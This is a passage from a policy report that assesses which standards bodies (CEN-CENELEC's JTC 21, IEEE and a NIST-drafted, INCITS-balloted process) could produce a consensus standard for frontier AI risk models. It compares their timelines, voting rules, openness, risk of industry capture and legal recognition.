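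The standard covers Article 17 of the Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to run a quality management system. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes the standard as a framework for governance, documentation and control over a system's life cycle. The October 2025 draft has clauses on a company's strategy for complying with the law, its staff's responsibilities, its suppliers, changes to the system, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. An annex explains how to consult people whose fundamental rights the system might affect.

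Such a standard, applied to the ransomware model from the opening section, could establish who was responsible for the estimate and whether anyone had revised it after an upgrade to the AI system. It would not help an auditor decide whether 0.45 was a reasonable probability of getting into the network. That question falls to the risk management standard, which is still unfinished. The drafts of the two standards were already inconsistent. The quality draft referred readers to Annex F of the risk management draft for more on fundamental rights, but the risk management draft that came out seven months later had no Annex F and covered the subject in Annex C.

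### The risk management draft and whether it requires numbers

Work on prEN 18228 started on 9 April 2024, according to *AI Risk Management* (2026), a project page from DIN, the German standards body. In late 2025 the working group was still going through more than 400 requests to reconsider parts of the text. Germany's public comment period closed on 11 November 2026 (DIN, 2026), so the committee probably has a large batch of comments to deal with or defer.

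The enquiry draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), takes its approach from product safety. A provider starts from the system's intended purpose and its reasonably foreseeable misuse. It then identifies hazards and the scenarios in which they could cause harm, estimates each risk, compares it with criteria for acceptable risk, and reduces it where necessary. It then judges the remaining risk, first for each hazard and then overall. The provider keeps collecting information once the system is on the market.

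The draft defines risk by the probability and severity of harm, but it does not appear to require numerical estimates. Its introduction and scope call for estimation without specifying figures, and they leave particular methods to other standards and regulations. ISO 14971, the medical device standard in the same product-safety tradition, lets manufacturers describe probability in words, and prEN 18228 probably will too. The clause on risk estimation takes up about two of the draft's 71 pages, which leaves little room for rules on combining experts' answers or handling dependence between steps.

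A provider must set objective criteria for acceptable risk, but the draft doesn't specify what level is acceptable, so the provider decides unless the law or a regulator intervenes. A regulator can compare the criteria for a tool that sorts job applications with existing discrimination law. No comparable body of law exists for a model that might help someone attack a power grid, and its provider could set criteria that the model already met.

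In other respects the draft is a better starting point than ISO/IEC 23894. It contains requirements, and it concerns harm to people rather than risks to the organisation. Its concept of foreseeable misuse includes intentional misuse, so it covers attackers, unlike the nuclear standard. Its definition of "provider", taken from the AI Act, includes developers of general-purpose models. Its reliance on intended purpose is a harder problem. The provider of a résumé screener can start from the product's intended purpose and identify ways it might fail, but a frontier model has no single purpose and can write marketing copy, malware or a chemistry tutorial. Its risk modellers would do better to start from the harm and work back to the people who might cause it.

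The working group planned to start a catalogue of AI risks in 2026, using contributions it had set aside so that it could finish the main draft. This catalogue could supply the shared scenarios for a frontier standard.

### Consensus or the deadline

The dates suggest that no committee could have met the first deadline JTC 21 missed, so that delay is weak evidence for critics of European standardisation who might say consensus breaks down under time pressure. M/593 allowed 23 months, while European standards take six years on average, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026). The Act entered into force only in August 2024, nine months before the original deadline, so the drafters spent the first year working towards a law whose text could still change. The risk management project started only a year before that deadline.

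The later delays are harder to blame on the request. In November 2025, after the October package, JTC 21 presented a new calendar with strict time limits for resolving comments. It expected the enquiry on the logging, transparency and oversight draft to begin on 23 January 2026, but it began four months later. The working group meant to finish the risk management draft by mid-December but sent it out in May. Of the four standards in the table, only EN 18286 met the target of late 2026.

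Disagreement alone doesn't explain these delays either, since the package had handed the latest drafts to a small group. According to ETUC, Commission officials told the November meeting that a shortage of technical expertise was the main cause. The Commission has an interest in blaming something other than its own deadline, but its review of the drafts nine months earlier had also found technical gaps. The same working group produced both the quality management standard, which advanced quickly, and the risk management draft, which attracted hundreds of requests for changes. This fits the pattern in SC 42, whose requirements, like those in the quality management standard, concern how companies organise themselves.

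If prEN 18228 comes out in March 2027, it will have taken almost exactly three years, close to the 38 months SC 42 needed for ISO/IEC 42001. Three years is a reasonable estimate for drafting, and a sponsor who gets a shorter deadline should expect the committee to drop part of the procedure to meet it. The Commission's steps add time. The public draft of EN 18286 appeared 29 months after the original request, and the citation in the Official Journal came after 41 months. On the same schedule, a request for a frontier standard in June 2027 would produce a public draft in November 2029 and a citation in November 2030, far too late for the first audits under the White House accord.

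### Who takes part, and who can check

About 200 people from 22 European countries registered for JTC 21's plenary in Copenhagen in November 2025, but the number who work for AI developers is not public. The committee's online platform shows which national body appointed each expert but not who employs them. A code of conduct also forbids participants to reveal one another's identity or affiliation without consent when they use information from outside the official minutes. Outsiders therefore cannot count seats by employer, which is the first check for capture.

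The two published counts of JTC 21's membership disagree. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that tracks lobbying, reported in January 2025 that companies and consultancies made up just over half of the committee. JTC 21's own task group on inclusiveness surveyed participants from March 2025 and, according to the Commission, found that civil society groups, public authorities, academics and independents make up more than half. The membership may have changed between the counts, but they may also have classified people differently. A consultant whose main client is a cloud company might describe herself as independent in a survey, while a campaigner would count her as industry. Neither figure shows how many experts work for frontier developers, or who wrote the risk management draft.

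In July 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory took the matter to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. It wanted the Commission to publish experts' affiliations, make consultants name their clients, release minutes and working documents, and apply rules on balanced representation like those for its own expert groups. The Commission replied that members of its expert groups must declare that they have no conflict of interest, and that applying this rule to JTC 21 would exclude AI providers, whose expertise it needs. It also argued that drafts and minutes are not part of EU law, and that releasing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC.

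The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, was not fully satisfied. In a letter of 30 April 2026, European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), she asked what legal means the Commission had to require more openness. She found no maladministration in her decision of 25 November, summarised in European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026). She accepted that the Commission reviews the substance of standards before approving them and is working to increase civil society's participation, but she encouraged it to press the standards bodies to be more transparent and suggested how. European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) announced the decision on 27 November.

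The Commission's argument about conflicts of interest is sound, but it only answers the demand for expert-group rules. Publishing the name of an expert's employer doesn't force the expert to leave. American committees under ANSI's rules disclose affiliations on request and still recruit many people from industry. If the Commission requests a frontier standard, it could make publishing affiliations a condition, although CEN and CENELEC might then refuse the request.

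JTC 21's finished standards are easier to see than its drafting process. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in March 2024 that harmonised standards form part of EU law and that the public interest in access to them overrides copyright. The Commission accepts that it must disclose them once it has cited them. A journalist could therefore read a cited European standard without buying it, whereas most of SC 42's standards have to be bought. The right doesn't cover drafts, and DIN sells the risk management draft from €173.40.

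### What the funded seats achieve

EU law names four kinds of interest that standards bodies must help to take part, and the Commission funds one organisation for each:

| Organisation | Represents | Average EU funding per year |
|---|---|---|
| Small Business Standards (SBS) | Small and medium-sized companies | €1.65 million |
| ANEC | Consumers | €1.37 million |
| ECOS | The environment | €833,000 |
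| ETUC | Workers | €366,000 |

The money covers all their work on standards, not only AI, but no other body assessed so far pays public-interest groups to attend on this scale. The funding has given them some influence in JTC 21. SBS, a business organisation but not one for large developers, leads the most relevant working group, which is responsible for both EN 18286 and the risk management draft. ANEC has experts in every working group and says in CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) that it contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning. ETUC chairs the inclusiveness task group and has worked on both standards, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Shaping European Standards Supporting the AI Act*. ECOS mostly monitors the work.

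None of the four has a vote. Votes go through the national bodies, and ETUC (2026) told committee officers in a January presentation that it doesn't have 34 experts to put one in each. It can issue a formal opinion on a draft, but it called this right "nice to have" with "limited teeth" and has rarely used it. It also said that only "professional" standardisers can afford to participate. These organisations get most of their influence from taking part in the drafting, and the October package weakened that influence by moving the late drafts into a small group.

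None of the four represents people concerned about catastrophic risk either. SaferAI, the non-profit behind the cyber risk models, attended the Copenhagen plenary through national delegations rather than as a funded organisation. Other civil society groups, including the children's rights foundation 5Rights and the equality bodies' network Equinet, take part under their own names. Their expertise is relevant to AI that screens job applicants or recommends videos to teenagers, but few of them could check the assumptions in a model of a cyberattack.

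### What a frontier standard would require

The first obstacle is that JTC 21's mandate covers only high-risk systems. JTC 21 could write a voluntary standard on frontier risk models without a request from the Commission, but the standard would not bring the presumption of conformity, and the Technical Boards' pause on outside proposals would be an obstacle while it lasts. A sponsor should therefore approach the Commission before approaching JTC 21. The Commission has good reason to listen, since its AI Office still has no agreed measure of "state of the art" risk modelling.

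JTC 21 would then need risk modellers who know frontier systems. It ran short of experts on high-risk systems, and these modellers would be harder to find, particularly while the committee still has the late drafts to finish and revise. Neither the United States nor China has a vote in CEN or CENELEC. Developers can join through offices in Europe, and observers from Japan and Canada attended the Copenhagen meeting, but governments outside Europe would see the result as a European standard. Within Europe, it would carry more legal weight than a standard from ASME or SC 42 alone.

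The committee would also have to choose a different starting point from the one in prEN 18228. It could keep the requirements on documentation, residual risk and monitoring, but replace the steps based on intended purpose with a set of harms whose causes every developer must trace. The request could state this explicitly and include requirements on dependence, uncertainty and expert judgement. If it required only "risk management", the committee could repeat the high-risk text with minor changes.

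On 6 October 2026 the Commission proposed changes to the EU's standardisation rules that aim to cut the average wait for a standard from six years to four, The Brussels Times reported. The changes would also allow wider use of outside technical specifications under defined conditions, let other standards organisations contribute, and let companies use interim results to support claims of conformity. If the European Parliament and the Council agree, a text written elsewhere could become useful in Europe before JTC 21 finishes its own.

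## Assessing IEEE

IEEE, the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, is one outside organisation that could write a consensus standard for AI risk models. Its standards arm, the IEEE Standards Association (IEEE SA), is best known for the standards behind Wi-Fi and Ethernet. Its AI standards have taken from six months to more than five years to develop, and it has no project on frontier risk models. Its main attractions are that many of its drafting groups are free to join and that it can draw on reliability engineers who already work with probabilistic risk assessment (PRA). Its main weakness is that the EU doesn't recognise it as an international standards body.

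### From authorisation to ballot

A project starts when one of IEEE's standards committees submits a project authorisation request, which sets the scope and says what kind of group will vote. If the IEEE SA Standards Board approves the request, the committee has four years to finish before it must ask for an extension or risk losing the project. Extensions are fairly common. For example, IEEE SA's *Full NesCom recommendations* (2025) proposed one for a software safety standard, until the end of 2027.

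A working group then writes the draft under one of two methods described in IEEE SA's *Standards Board Bylaws*. Under the individual method, people take part based on their own qualifications, and only the group's officers have to pay for membership. Under the entity method, the members are organisations, such as companies, non-profits, universities and government agencies. Each has one vote and must pay for membership, and its representative may act on its instructions. Organisations that haven't paid can observe meetings but can't get the drafts.

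The finished draft goes to a separate ballot group, which is open to any interested IEEE SA member and to anyone else who pays a fee for that ballot. IEEE SA's *Standards Board Operations Manual* limits each interest category to one-third of the group. At least 75% of the group must return a ballot, abstentions must make up less than 30% of those ballots, and at least 75% of the yes and no votes must be yes. A no vote counts against the draft only if it comes with comments.

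The working group has to answer every comment and try to resolve the objections behind each no vote. It sends unresolved objections and any substantive changes back to the ballot group, whose members can change their votes. Meanwhile, outsiders can buy the draft and comment on it during a 60-day public review. Once a draft reaches 75% approval, the working group can set aside new comments on parts that haven't changed and aren't already in dispute. A civil society group that notices a missing requirement late may therefore have to wait for the next edition. It couldn't appeal on the substance either, because IEEE SA hears appeals only on procedure.

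The formal steps take only about four months: a 15-day invitation to join the ballot, the 60-day review, one 10-day second ballot and the 40-day wait before a board meeting. Almost all of the development time goes on writing the draft and arguing about it.

### Six months or five years

| Document | Subject | Authorised | Finished | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE 7000 | Ethical concerns in system design | June 2016 | Published September 2021 | 62 |
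| IEEE 7001 | Transparency of autonomous systems | December 2016 | Published March 2022 | 63 |
| IEEE 3119 | Buying AI systems | 2021 | Approved March 2025 | About 40 |
| IEEE 3559 | Language models in smart homes | March 2025 | Approved February 2026 | 11 |
| IEEE 3834 | Text collections for training energy-market models | March 2025 | Approved September 2025 | Under 6 |

The two slowest standards, IEEE 7000 (IEEE SA, 2021) and IEEE 7001, ran past the four-year limit. IEEE 7000 gives engineers a process for identifying the values of people affected by a system, turning those values into requirements and tracing them through the design. IEEE 7001 sets measurable levels of transparency so that an assessor can determine how far a system complies (IEEE SA, 2022). Its intended audiences include users, certifiers, accident investigators and the general public (IEEE SA, *How To Make Autonomous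 Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy*). It grades each audience's needs separately, which is a useful precedent because a risk-model standard would have to grade the parts of a model separately.

IEEE 3119 covers the steps of a purchase, from defining the problem to evaluating vendors, negotiating the contract and monitoring it afterwards (abstract reproduced in ICTlogy's *IEEE Approved Draft Standard for the Procurement of Artificial Intelligence*). The IEEE SA board approved it at the March meeting that authorised the two fastest projects in the table (IEEE SA, 2025). The board approved the energy-market standard in September (IEEE SA, 2025) and the smart-home standard the following February (IEEE SA, 2026).

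The standards that IEEE developed quickly are narrow, and few people outside their industries have reason to object to them. A standard for AI risk models would raise some companies' risk estimates, so its pace would probably be closer to that of IEEE 7000. At that pace, a standard authorised by the board in March 2027 would appear in May 2032, a year after ASME's projected first edition. At the pace of IEEE 3119, it would be ready in the second half of 2030, around the time SC 42 would finish. A sponsor who started with a good draft could finish much sooner than either date.

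IEEE also offers trial-use standards, which its manual recommends for technologies so new that the concepts are still developing. These go through the normal ballot but expire after three years, and users can comment for at least part of that time. To keep the standard from lapsing, the committee has to start a revision and ballot it again. The expiry date is an advantage in AI, where evidence goes out of date quickly, but the committee couldn't amend the standard in the meantime and would have to begin the revision early to avoid a gap.

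### The nearest projects

No project in the Standards Board's approval lists from February 2025 to mid-September 2026 names frontier AI or catastrophic risk in its title. The closest match on quantification is P3867, a project on risk quantification and auditing in medical AI that the board authorised in mid-2026 (IEEE SA, 2026). Other projects cover benchmarks for AI agents, the safe deployment of chatbots, and trustworthy generative AI in business software. Some of these could improve the test results that go into a risk model, but none is about turning those results into probabilities.

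The most relevant IEEE project is P3396, a recommended practice for defining and evaluating AI risk and safety. IEEE SA authorised it in September 2023, but three years later the board had not approved a finished text. *A First-Principles Based Risk Assessment Framework and the IEEE P3396 Standard* (2025), written by officers of IEEE's AI committees, explains the thinking behind the project. It separates process risks, which come from how people build or operate a system, from outcome risks, which come from what the system produces. It then sorts outputs by the kind of information they contain, so that a false statement and an unsafe instruction call for different measures.

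This would help modellers list what an AI system might contribute to an attack, but not estimate the probabilities. P3396 is also a recommended practice, which in IEEE's usage means it uses "should" where a standard would use "shall", so a developer that promised to follow it could still depart from almost any clause. A sponsor would do better to propose a new project than to expand P3396, especially as its four-year term ends in 2027.

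A second project, P8000.1, is further along and has more ambitious plans for measurement. IEEE SA's *IEEE 8000 Working Group* describes seven scores for an AI system, including one for technical robustness and safety, which certification schemes are expected to use. The working group approved its first draft in April 2026. But a safety score doesn't estimate how likely a harm is, and two systems with the same score could add very different amounts to the risk of a cyberattack. The project also uses the entity method, so independent modellers can't vote in the working group unless they represent a member organisation.

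### Reliability engineers down the corridor

IEEE's AI committee is large, but it is less clear that its members have the expertise to write a standard for AI risk models. On a single day in September 2025, the board authorised eight new projects for the committee, including one on AI platforms for the poultry industry. Work of that kind doesn't produce people who can estimate the probability of a biological attack.

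The better candidates are in other parts of IEEE. Its nuclear power committee revised its guide to reliability analysis in 2026 and is revising IEEE 1082, its guide to including human error in nuclear probabilistic risk assessment (PRA). People who do this work regularly estimate probabilities for events with little data. They also know that one mistake makes the next more likely, a dependence that most AI risk models leave out.

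IEEE's Reliability Society has an even closer precedent in IEEE 1413, a standard for predicting hardware reliability that it revised in February 2026. The 2010 edition specified what a prediction report must contain for a reader to judge whether the result is credible, including the assumptions and the sources of uncertainty. It didn't choose among prediction methods. A standard for AI risk models needs much the same structure, because there are still several competing modelling methods.

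These engineers could fill part of the gap. Like ASME's PRA specialists, they mostly study equipment and honest mistakes, so IEEE would still need specialists in attackers and people who have tested frontier systems. IEEE also overlaps with the nuclear PRA community, so it would compete with ASME for some of the same experts. Its advantage over ASME is that it has both AI specialists and reliability engineers, and its rules let two or more committees share a project. A sponsor should ask for a shared project in the authorisation request, since an AI committee working alone might never consult the reliability engineers.

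### Free to draft, not free to vote

An independent risk modeller can join an individual-method working group, read the drafts and argue over wording without paying a membership fee, although a group may charge for meetings. Access is more open than at SC 42, where it depends on each national body's rules. Voting in the final ballot costs money, according to StandICT.eu's *Transparency of Autonomous Systems*. Independent modellers, whose votes the ballot needs for balance, would have to pay this fee, but a sponsor could cover it.

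Under the entity method, every organisation has to pay before it can vote, even on the working draft. This method does help prevent capture, because a developer gets one vote however many employees it sends, whereas under the individual method it could send twenty engineers who each vote. IEEE can combine the votes of people affiliated with a dominating company into one, but only after the Standards Board agrees that dominance exists. On balance the individual method suits this standard better, since many of the best independent modellers would take part as individuals. The sponsor has to choose the method at the start because the authorisation request names the type of ballot.

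Even with the one-third limit, AI developers can block a draft at IEEE if they fill their permitted share of the ballot group and vote together. In a group of 36, the limit allows 12 developers. If everyone votes and only the 12 developers reject the draft over a clause on dependence between steps, it gets 67% approval and fails, because it needs 75%. The same vote would pass under the two-thirds threshold that ANSI gives as an example. When the working group writes the clause, it will know that developers can block the draft.

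The limit also applies only to the ballot group. The working group writes the text and decides how to answer comments, and the rules don't cap developers' share of it unless someone shows that they dominate it. Individual voters choose their own interest category based on their technical background, so a developer's employee with a long university career might register as an academic.

IEEE makes such problems easier to detect than SC 42 or JTC 21 do. Participants must disclose their employers and anyone else who pays for their participation, and the minutes of each meeting record this beside their names. Once the board approves a standard, people can request a list of the ballot group's members, with their affiliations and categories, so outsiders can count developers' votes, but only after the ballot is over.

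IEEE normally sells its standards, but it gives away IEEE 7000 and IEEE 7001, and a sponsor should ask it to make a standard for AI risk models free too. Clear drafting is especially important because IEEE doesn't issue interpretations of its standards, so a developer and its auditor couldn't ask it to settle a disagreement about what a clause meant.

### Whether IEEE counts as international

IEEE has members all over the world, and engineers in nearly every country use its Wi-Fi standard. The United States and the EU have long disagreed about whether that makes its standards "international". The EU's standardisation law, Regulation 1025/2012, defines an international standard as one from an international standardisation body, and names only ISO, IEC and the International Telecommunication Union. The United States judges a body by how it works, using the WTO committee's six principles, so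 a private association can qualify.

The United States and the EU have each written their view into trade agreements. Under the 2020 agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada, a standard can count as international wherever the body that wrote it is based, and whether or not that body limits participation to national delegations. The EU's agreement with Japan, in force since 2019, lists the bodies whose standards count, and IEEE isn't among them.

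The European argument is partly about representation. In ISO, a small country has a vote even if none of its companies makes the product, while at IEEE its influence depends on its engineers turning up and paying to take part. Recognising only a few bodies also reduces the risk of conflicting standards. The American side replies that national delegations don't guarantee quality or openness, and that the internet runs on standards no national delegation voted on. American companies are also well represented in bodies like IEEE, so both sides have an interest in the outcome.

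In a 2012 case about dolphin-safe tuna labels, the WTO's Appellate Body relied on the six principles and found that the organisation behind one labelling scheme didn't qualify, because new countries could join only by invitation. The ruling supports the American emphasis on procedure, but it didn't decide whether an association of individuals and companies is open enough.

In Europe, an IEEE standard would for now count only as technical evidence, as would an ASME standard. That status could improve if the European Commission's October proposal to make wider use of outside specifications becomes law.

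China has a different reason for caution. In May 2019 the US Commerce Department put the telecoms company Huawei on its Entity List, which restricts exports of American technology. IEEE, which is incorporated in New York, then told its journals not to use Huawei employees as reviewers or editors. Chinese scientists protested, and Zhang Haixia, a professor at Peking University, resigned from the boards of two IEEE journals. IEEE lifted the restriction within days, after the department clarified how the rules applied.

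The restriction covered journals, and Huawei's employees could still attend standards meetings and vote. The episode is therefore weak evidence that IEEE would shut Chinese engineers out of a committee on AI risk. But it shows how quickly American export rules can affect IEEE's technical work, and frontier AI is a more sensitive subject than telecoms was in 2019. Open meetings and published drafts would reduce the legal risk, since export controls mostly target information that isn't public. They would also prevent the committee from discussing unpublished evidence about attacks.

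A sponsor can avoid much of the recognition problem by taking a finished IEEE text to ISO and IEC. IEEE 7000, for example, became a joint international standard, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2022), in November 2022, 14 months after IEEE published it, and Denmark adopted the joint text as a national standard. A risk-model standard would face a harder vote, because national bodies that didn't help draft it could object to its requirements. The sponsor should therefore invite SC 42's risk specialists into the working group from the start and use definitions compatible with the AI Act.

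## Assessing NIST-convened drafting and a US committee ballot

In June 2026 the InterNational Committee for Information Technology Standards (INCITS), an American committee that also runs the US side of SC 42's work, invited people to help write a framework for managing the risks of frontier AI. IEEE has no project on that subject. The INCITS framework is the active project closest to a standard for AI risk models, though it will probably contain little on what makes a risk estimate sound. A sponsor who wants more on that question could ask NIST to write a first draft and hand it to INCITS for a ballot. NIST has been piloting this arrangement since March 2025, but by late July 2026 neither of its first two drafts had reached a standards body.

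### What NIST does before a ballot

NIST, which is part of the Commerce Department, mostly convenes people and writes drafts. A January 2021 law required it to write its best-known AI document, the AI Risk Management Framework, within two years. NIST asked the public for ideas that July, published a concept paper in December and full drafts in March and August 2022, and held three workshops. More than 240 organisations sent about 400 sets of formal comments. NIST published the framework on 26 January 2023, 18 months after its first request.

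ASME took almost three times as long to produce its nuclear standard as NIST took to produce its AI Risk Management Framework. NIST was faster partly because nobody voted. Its staff read the comments and decided which to accept, without having to resolve each objection or hear appeals, so the framework isn't a consensus standard. It is also loose, sorting risk management into four functions (govern, map, measure and manage) and letting organisations choose their own methods and risk tolerance.

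In the newer process, NIST also hands its text to a standards body. It writes this text, called a "zero draft", from public input before any standards body has started work. NIST first asks which topics matter most, then publishes a concept paper or outline, followed by a draft, which it revises as comments arrive. It then submits the result as a proposal for a new project. NIST aims to save the committee time and to hear from people who would never join one. Dunietz's *AI Standards Zero Drafts* lists four channels for input: email, listening sessions that outside groups organise, a working group of federal agencies, and NIST's AI consortium, which has more than 280 members from industry, universities and non-profits. NIST warns that a standards body will probably change whatever it receives.

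NIST chose two of the four topics it offered. The first draft, on public documentation of AI models and datasets, came out in July 2026, 16 months after the pilot began, and was open for comment until 16 September. For the second topic, testing and evaluation, NIST released an outline on 29 July 2025 and took comments until 12 September, according to Akin Gump's *NIST Releases and Seeks Comments on Outline for AI Testing* (2025). A year later, the second topic still had only an outline. The planned text will be a general framework without specific testing methods, so, like SC 42's testing project, it won't help modellers turn test scores into probabilities.

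### What the developers' forum asked for

The Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that the leading developers support, argued in its comments on the outline that testers can specify in advance what a narrow system should do, such as diagnose pneumonia from an X-ray, but can't do the same for a general-purpose model (Frontier Model Forum, 2025). It asked NIST to add an appendix with separate guidance for the most advanced models, based on practices in the Forum's technical reports, and to contribute the draft to SC 42. It also asked for clear rules for bringing in specialists such as virologists. A standard for risk models would need such rules too.

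The Forum's most consequential request concerned marginal risk, the added risk shown in the ransomware table by comparing attacks with and without AI. The Forum's comparison also includes "other available applications", which could mean rival AI models. Suppose three developers each sell a model that would raise expected damage from $12 million to $54 million a year. Each could compare its model with the other two and report almost no added risk, although AI had added $42 million a year in expected damage. A standard for risk models would have to specify the comparison or require developers to report added risk both with and without rivals' models in the comparison.

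NIST is taking suggestions for future zero drafts, so a sponsor could propose AI risk models, but the topic might not qualify. NIST wants subjects that have a scientific basis, are mature enough to standardise, and are clearly separate from existing projects. It also hasn't committed to continuing after the pilot. A proposal limited to documentation, dependence between steps, and the handling of expert judgement would have a better chance than one covering every part of a risk model. It could also build on NIST AI 800-1, the draft guidelines for managing the misuse of AI models, in which NIST already asks developers to anticipate and measure misuse risk. NIST published the second draft in January 2025.

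### The government's own evaluators

NIST also houses a small centre that tests frontier models. It began as the US AI Safety Institute and was renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and, recently, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The latest name follows a government-wide change of vocabulary described in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026).

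In May 2026 the centre signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate models before release. Developers may supply versions with reduced safeguards under these agreements, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026). CDO Magazine reported that the centre had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased systems.

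The centre's staff have tested frontier systems and don't work for the companies that build them, so they could offer expertise with less risk of capture. If a committee disagreed about the clause on dependence, the staff might know from their own tests whether models that write better malware also hide it better.

The centre is poorly equipped to help, though. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report of 8 November, puts its budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. The government hired a director in April and fired him within days. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that his successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head. The centre has also stopped publishing its evaluations, and in August members of Congress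 began asking why. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the AP that the White House had recently asked the centre to report to it informally. Some people think closer ties to the president could bring the centre more money.

Congress could make the centre more secure by establishing it in law and authorising its funding. In June the House Science Committee advanced a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte that would do both (Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026)). Until such a bill passes, a sponsor should ask for two or three named evaluators to join the drafting, with written permission to discuss their findings in general terms and to vote against a weak draft.

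### INCITS project 594

INCITS writes American National Standards under ANSI's rules. The Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a trade association whose members include Amazon, Google and Microsoft, runs INCITS. The new project is INCITS 594202x, "Framework for Managing Unique Risks from Frontier AI", where "202x" is a placeholder for the publication year. *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), ANSI's 16 June call for participants, describes a framework that would cover all of risk management for the most advanced general-purpose systems. It gives cyberattacks and biological threats as examples of the risks.

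Rohit Israni, who runs CertientAI, chairs the INCITS committee on AI. The call doesn't identify who proposed the project or who will edit the text. It quotes only Israni and Chris Meserole, the Frontier Model Forum's executive director, who also moderated a session on the project at ANSI's summit in Denver in July. Meserole's prominence suggests that the Forum helped start the work. But the Forum's *Publications* page lists its comments to NIST and nothing on the INCITS project, so the extent of the Forum's role is unclear.

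The call invites industry, government, academia and civil society to contact INCITS but does not mention fees. Even the government pays for membership. In June, NIST (2026) gave notice that it would buy a membership from ITI for December 2026 to November 2027, including a seat on INCITS's Executive Board and access to the AI committee. A small non-profit should ask about fees and possible reductions before planning to take part.

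Members join as organisations, with one vote each. INCITS procedures divide a project into milestones, starting with approval of the proposal. The committee then writes the text and puts it out for public review, and the Executive Board votes on it before ANSI decides whether to make it an American National Standard. As a guide to what the draft would need, ANSI's usual example of sufficient support is two-thirds of those voting. INCITS was revising its procedures at the start of 2026, so a sponsor should read the current edition before planning around a particular vote. The procedures also cover technical reports, which carry less weight than standards. Meserole called the document a standard, but "framework" could describe either a standard or a technical report.

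The project appears to be in its early stages. ANSI's programme for the Denver session, *Accelerating the Digital Economy through AI and Quantum* (2026), refers to a "newly approved framework". That almost certainly means INCITS had approved the project, since ANSI was still recruiting people to write the framework six weeks earlier. Neither the call nor the programme gives a timetable.

### Whether the framework would cover risk estimates

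A framework for the whole of risk management has to include risk assessment, so the project could address the quality of estimates, but it seems likely to give this little attention. According to the programme, the framework draws on "the risk management processes published by leading developers". Ziosi and colleagues found that those processes often leave out how a test result translates into likelihood and severity. A committee that starts from them could easily carry this gap into the standard.

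The discussion in Denver supports the same conclusion. ANSI's summary, *Accelerating the Digital Economy* (2026), reports that speakers considered how capability thresholds and threat modelling could replace data that doesn't exist yet, and how to write standards abstract enough to last. Threat modelling, which identifies who might attack and how, is the first half of a risk model. The second half estimates how often attackers would succeed. A capability threshold replaces that estimate with a rule set by the developer, for example that a system able to pass a certain hacking test needs stronger safeguards.

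Many developers will prefer thresholds because they are quick to apply and don't lend false precision to guesses. But someone still has to decide where to set a threshold, and that decision depends on how likely they think harm is above and below it. A standard for risk models would require the developer to write down that judgment.

A sponsor could either join the project now and argue for a chapter on technical adequacy, or propose a companion standard on risk models, which the main framework would cite. The companion is probably better because the committee wants a durable, abstract text, while rules on evidence and dependence need frequent revision. INCITS could revise a separate document without reopening the framework.

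The project also affects sponsors who prefer another American body. ANSI's rules give anyone 30 days after a project is announced to object that it duplicates an existing or planned American National Standard. NIST's *Procedures for the Development of American National Standards* (2025), which follow those rules, require the developer to meet the objector within 90 days and finish the discussion before public review. If ASME announced a standard for AI risk models, a company that preferred the INCITS framework could use this rule to delay the project, but not to stop it. A sponsor should still state clearly in the scope that the standard concerns the soundness of estimates and leaves general risk management to INCITS.

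### A vote run by NIST

NIST can also run a ballot itself, though it rarely does. ANSI has accredited NIST's Information Technology Laboratory, or the laboratory's predecessors, since October 1984. The laboratory uses a canvass, a postal-style vote without a standing committee. It lists organisations and individuals whom the standard would affect, gives them 30 days to say whether they want to take part, and then sends them the text with another 30 days to vote. Approval requires a majority of everyone on the list and two-thirds of those voting. Anyone whose objection NIST can't resolve may appeal on procedural grounds, and voters see the unresolved objections in a further 30-day round.

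The formal steps could take as little as three and a half months if the 45-day public review runs alongside the first vote. NIST would also assemble the voters, so no trade association would have to run the ballot. The obstacle is the laboratory's accredited scope, which covers "information exchange relating to automatic data processing and related systems". Its well-known standard for exchanging fingerprint data suits that scope. A standard on estimating the probability of a cyberattack would fit that scope poorly, and ANSI would probably have to approve a wider one first. A canvass would also leave one government agency in charge of both the text and the list of voters, which is a weakness when that agency is under political pressure.

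### How long both stages would take

If NIST took up AI risk models in January 2027 and worked at the pace of its pilot, it would publish an outline around June 2027 and a full draft in May 2028. In the pilot, the outline on testing appeared nearly five months after the start, and the documentation draft took 16 months. If the committee then took 22 months, as ASME did between its second public draft and its first edition, the standard would come out in March 2030, 13 months before the ASME projection and three months before the SC 42 projection.

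The June 2027 outline may be more valuable than finishing a few months sooner, because auditors under the White House accord could cite it as an independent document. It would have to be more specific than the outline on testing and at least list what a risk model must document.

NIST has been slow to update its AI guidance. It published the Risk Management Framework two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, but didn't publish a supplement on generative AI until July 2024, even though the supplement didn't need a vote. Revising a consensus standard could take longer, because the changes would have to go back through the committee.

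### Free comments and paid votes

The drafting stage is more open than any process the other bodies offer. Anyone can email NIST a comment without joining an organisation or paying a fee, and the comments become part of the public record. A rights group in Kenya or a biosecurity researcher with only a few hours to spare can influence the text. However, NIST doesn't have to reply to comments or explain why it ignored a suggestion.

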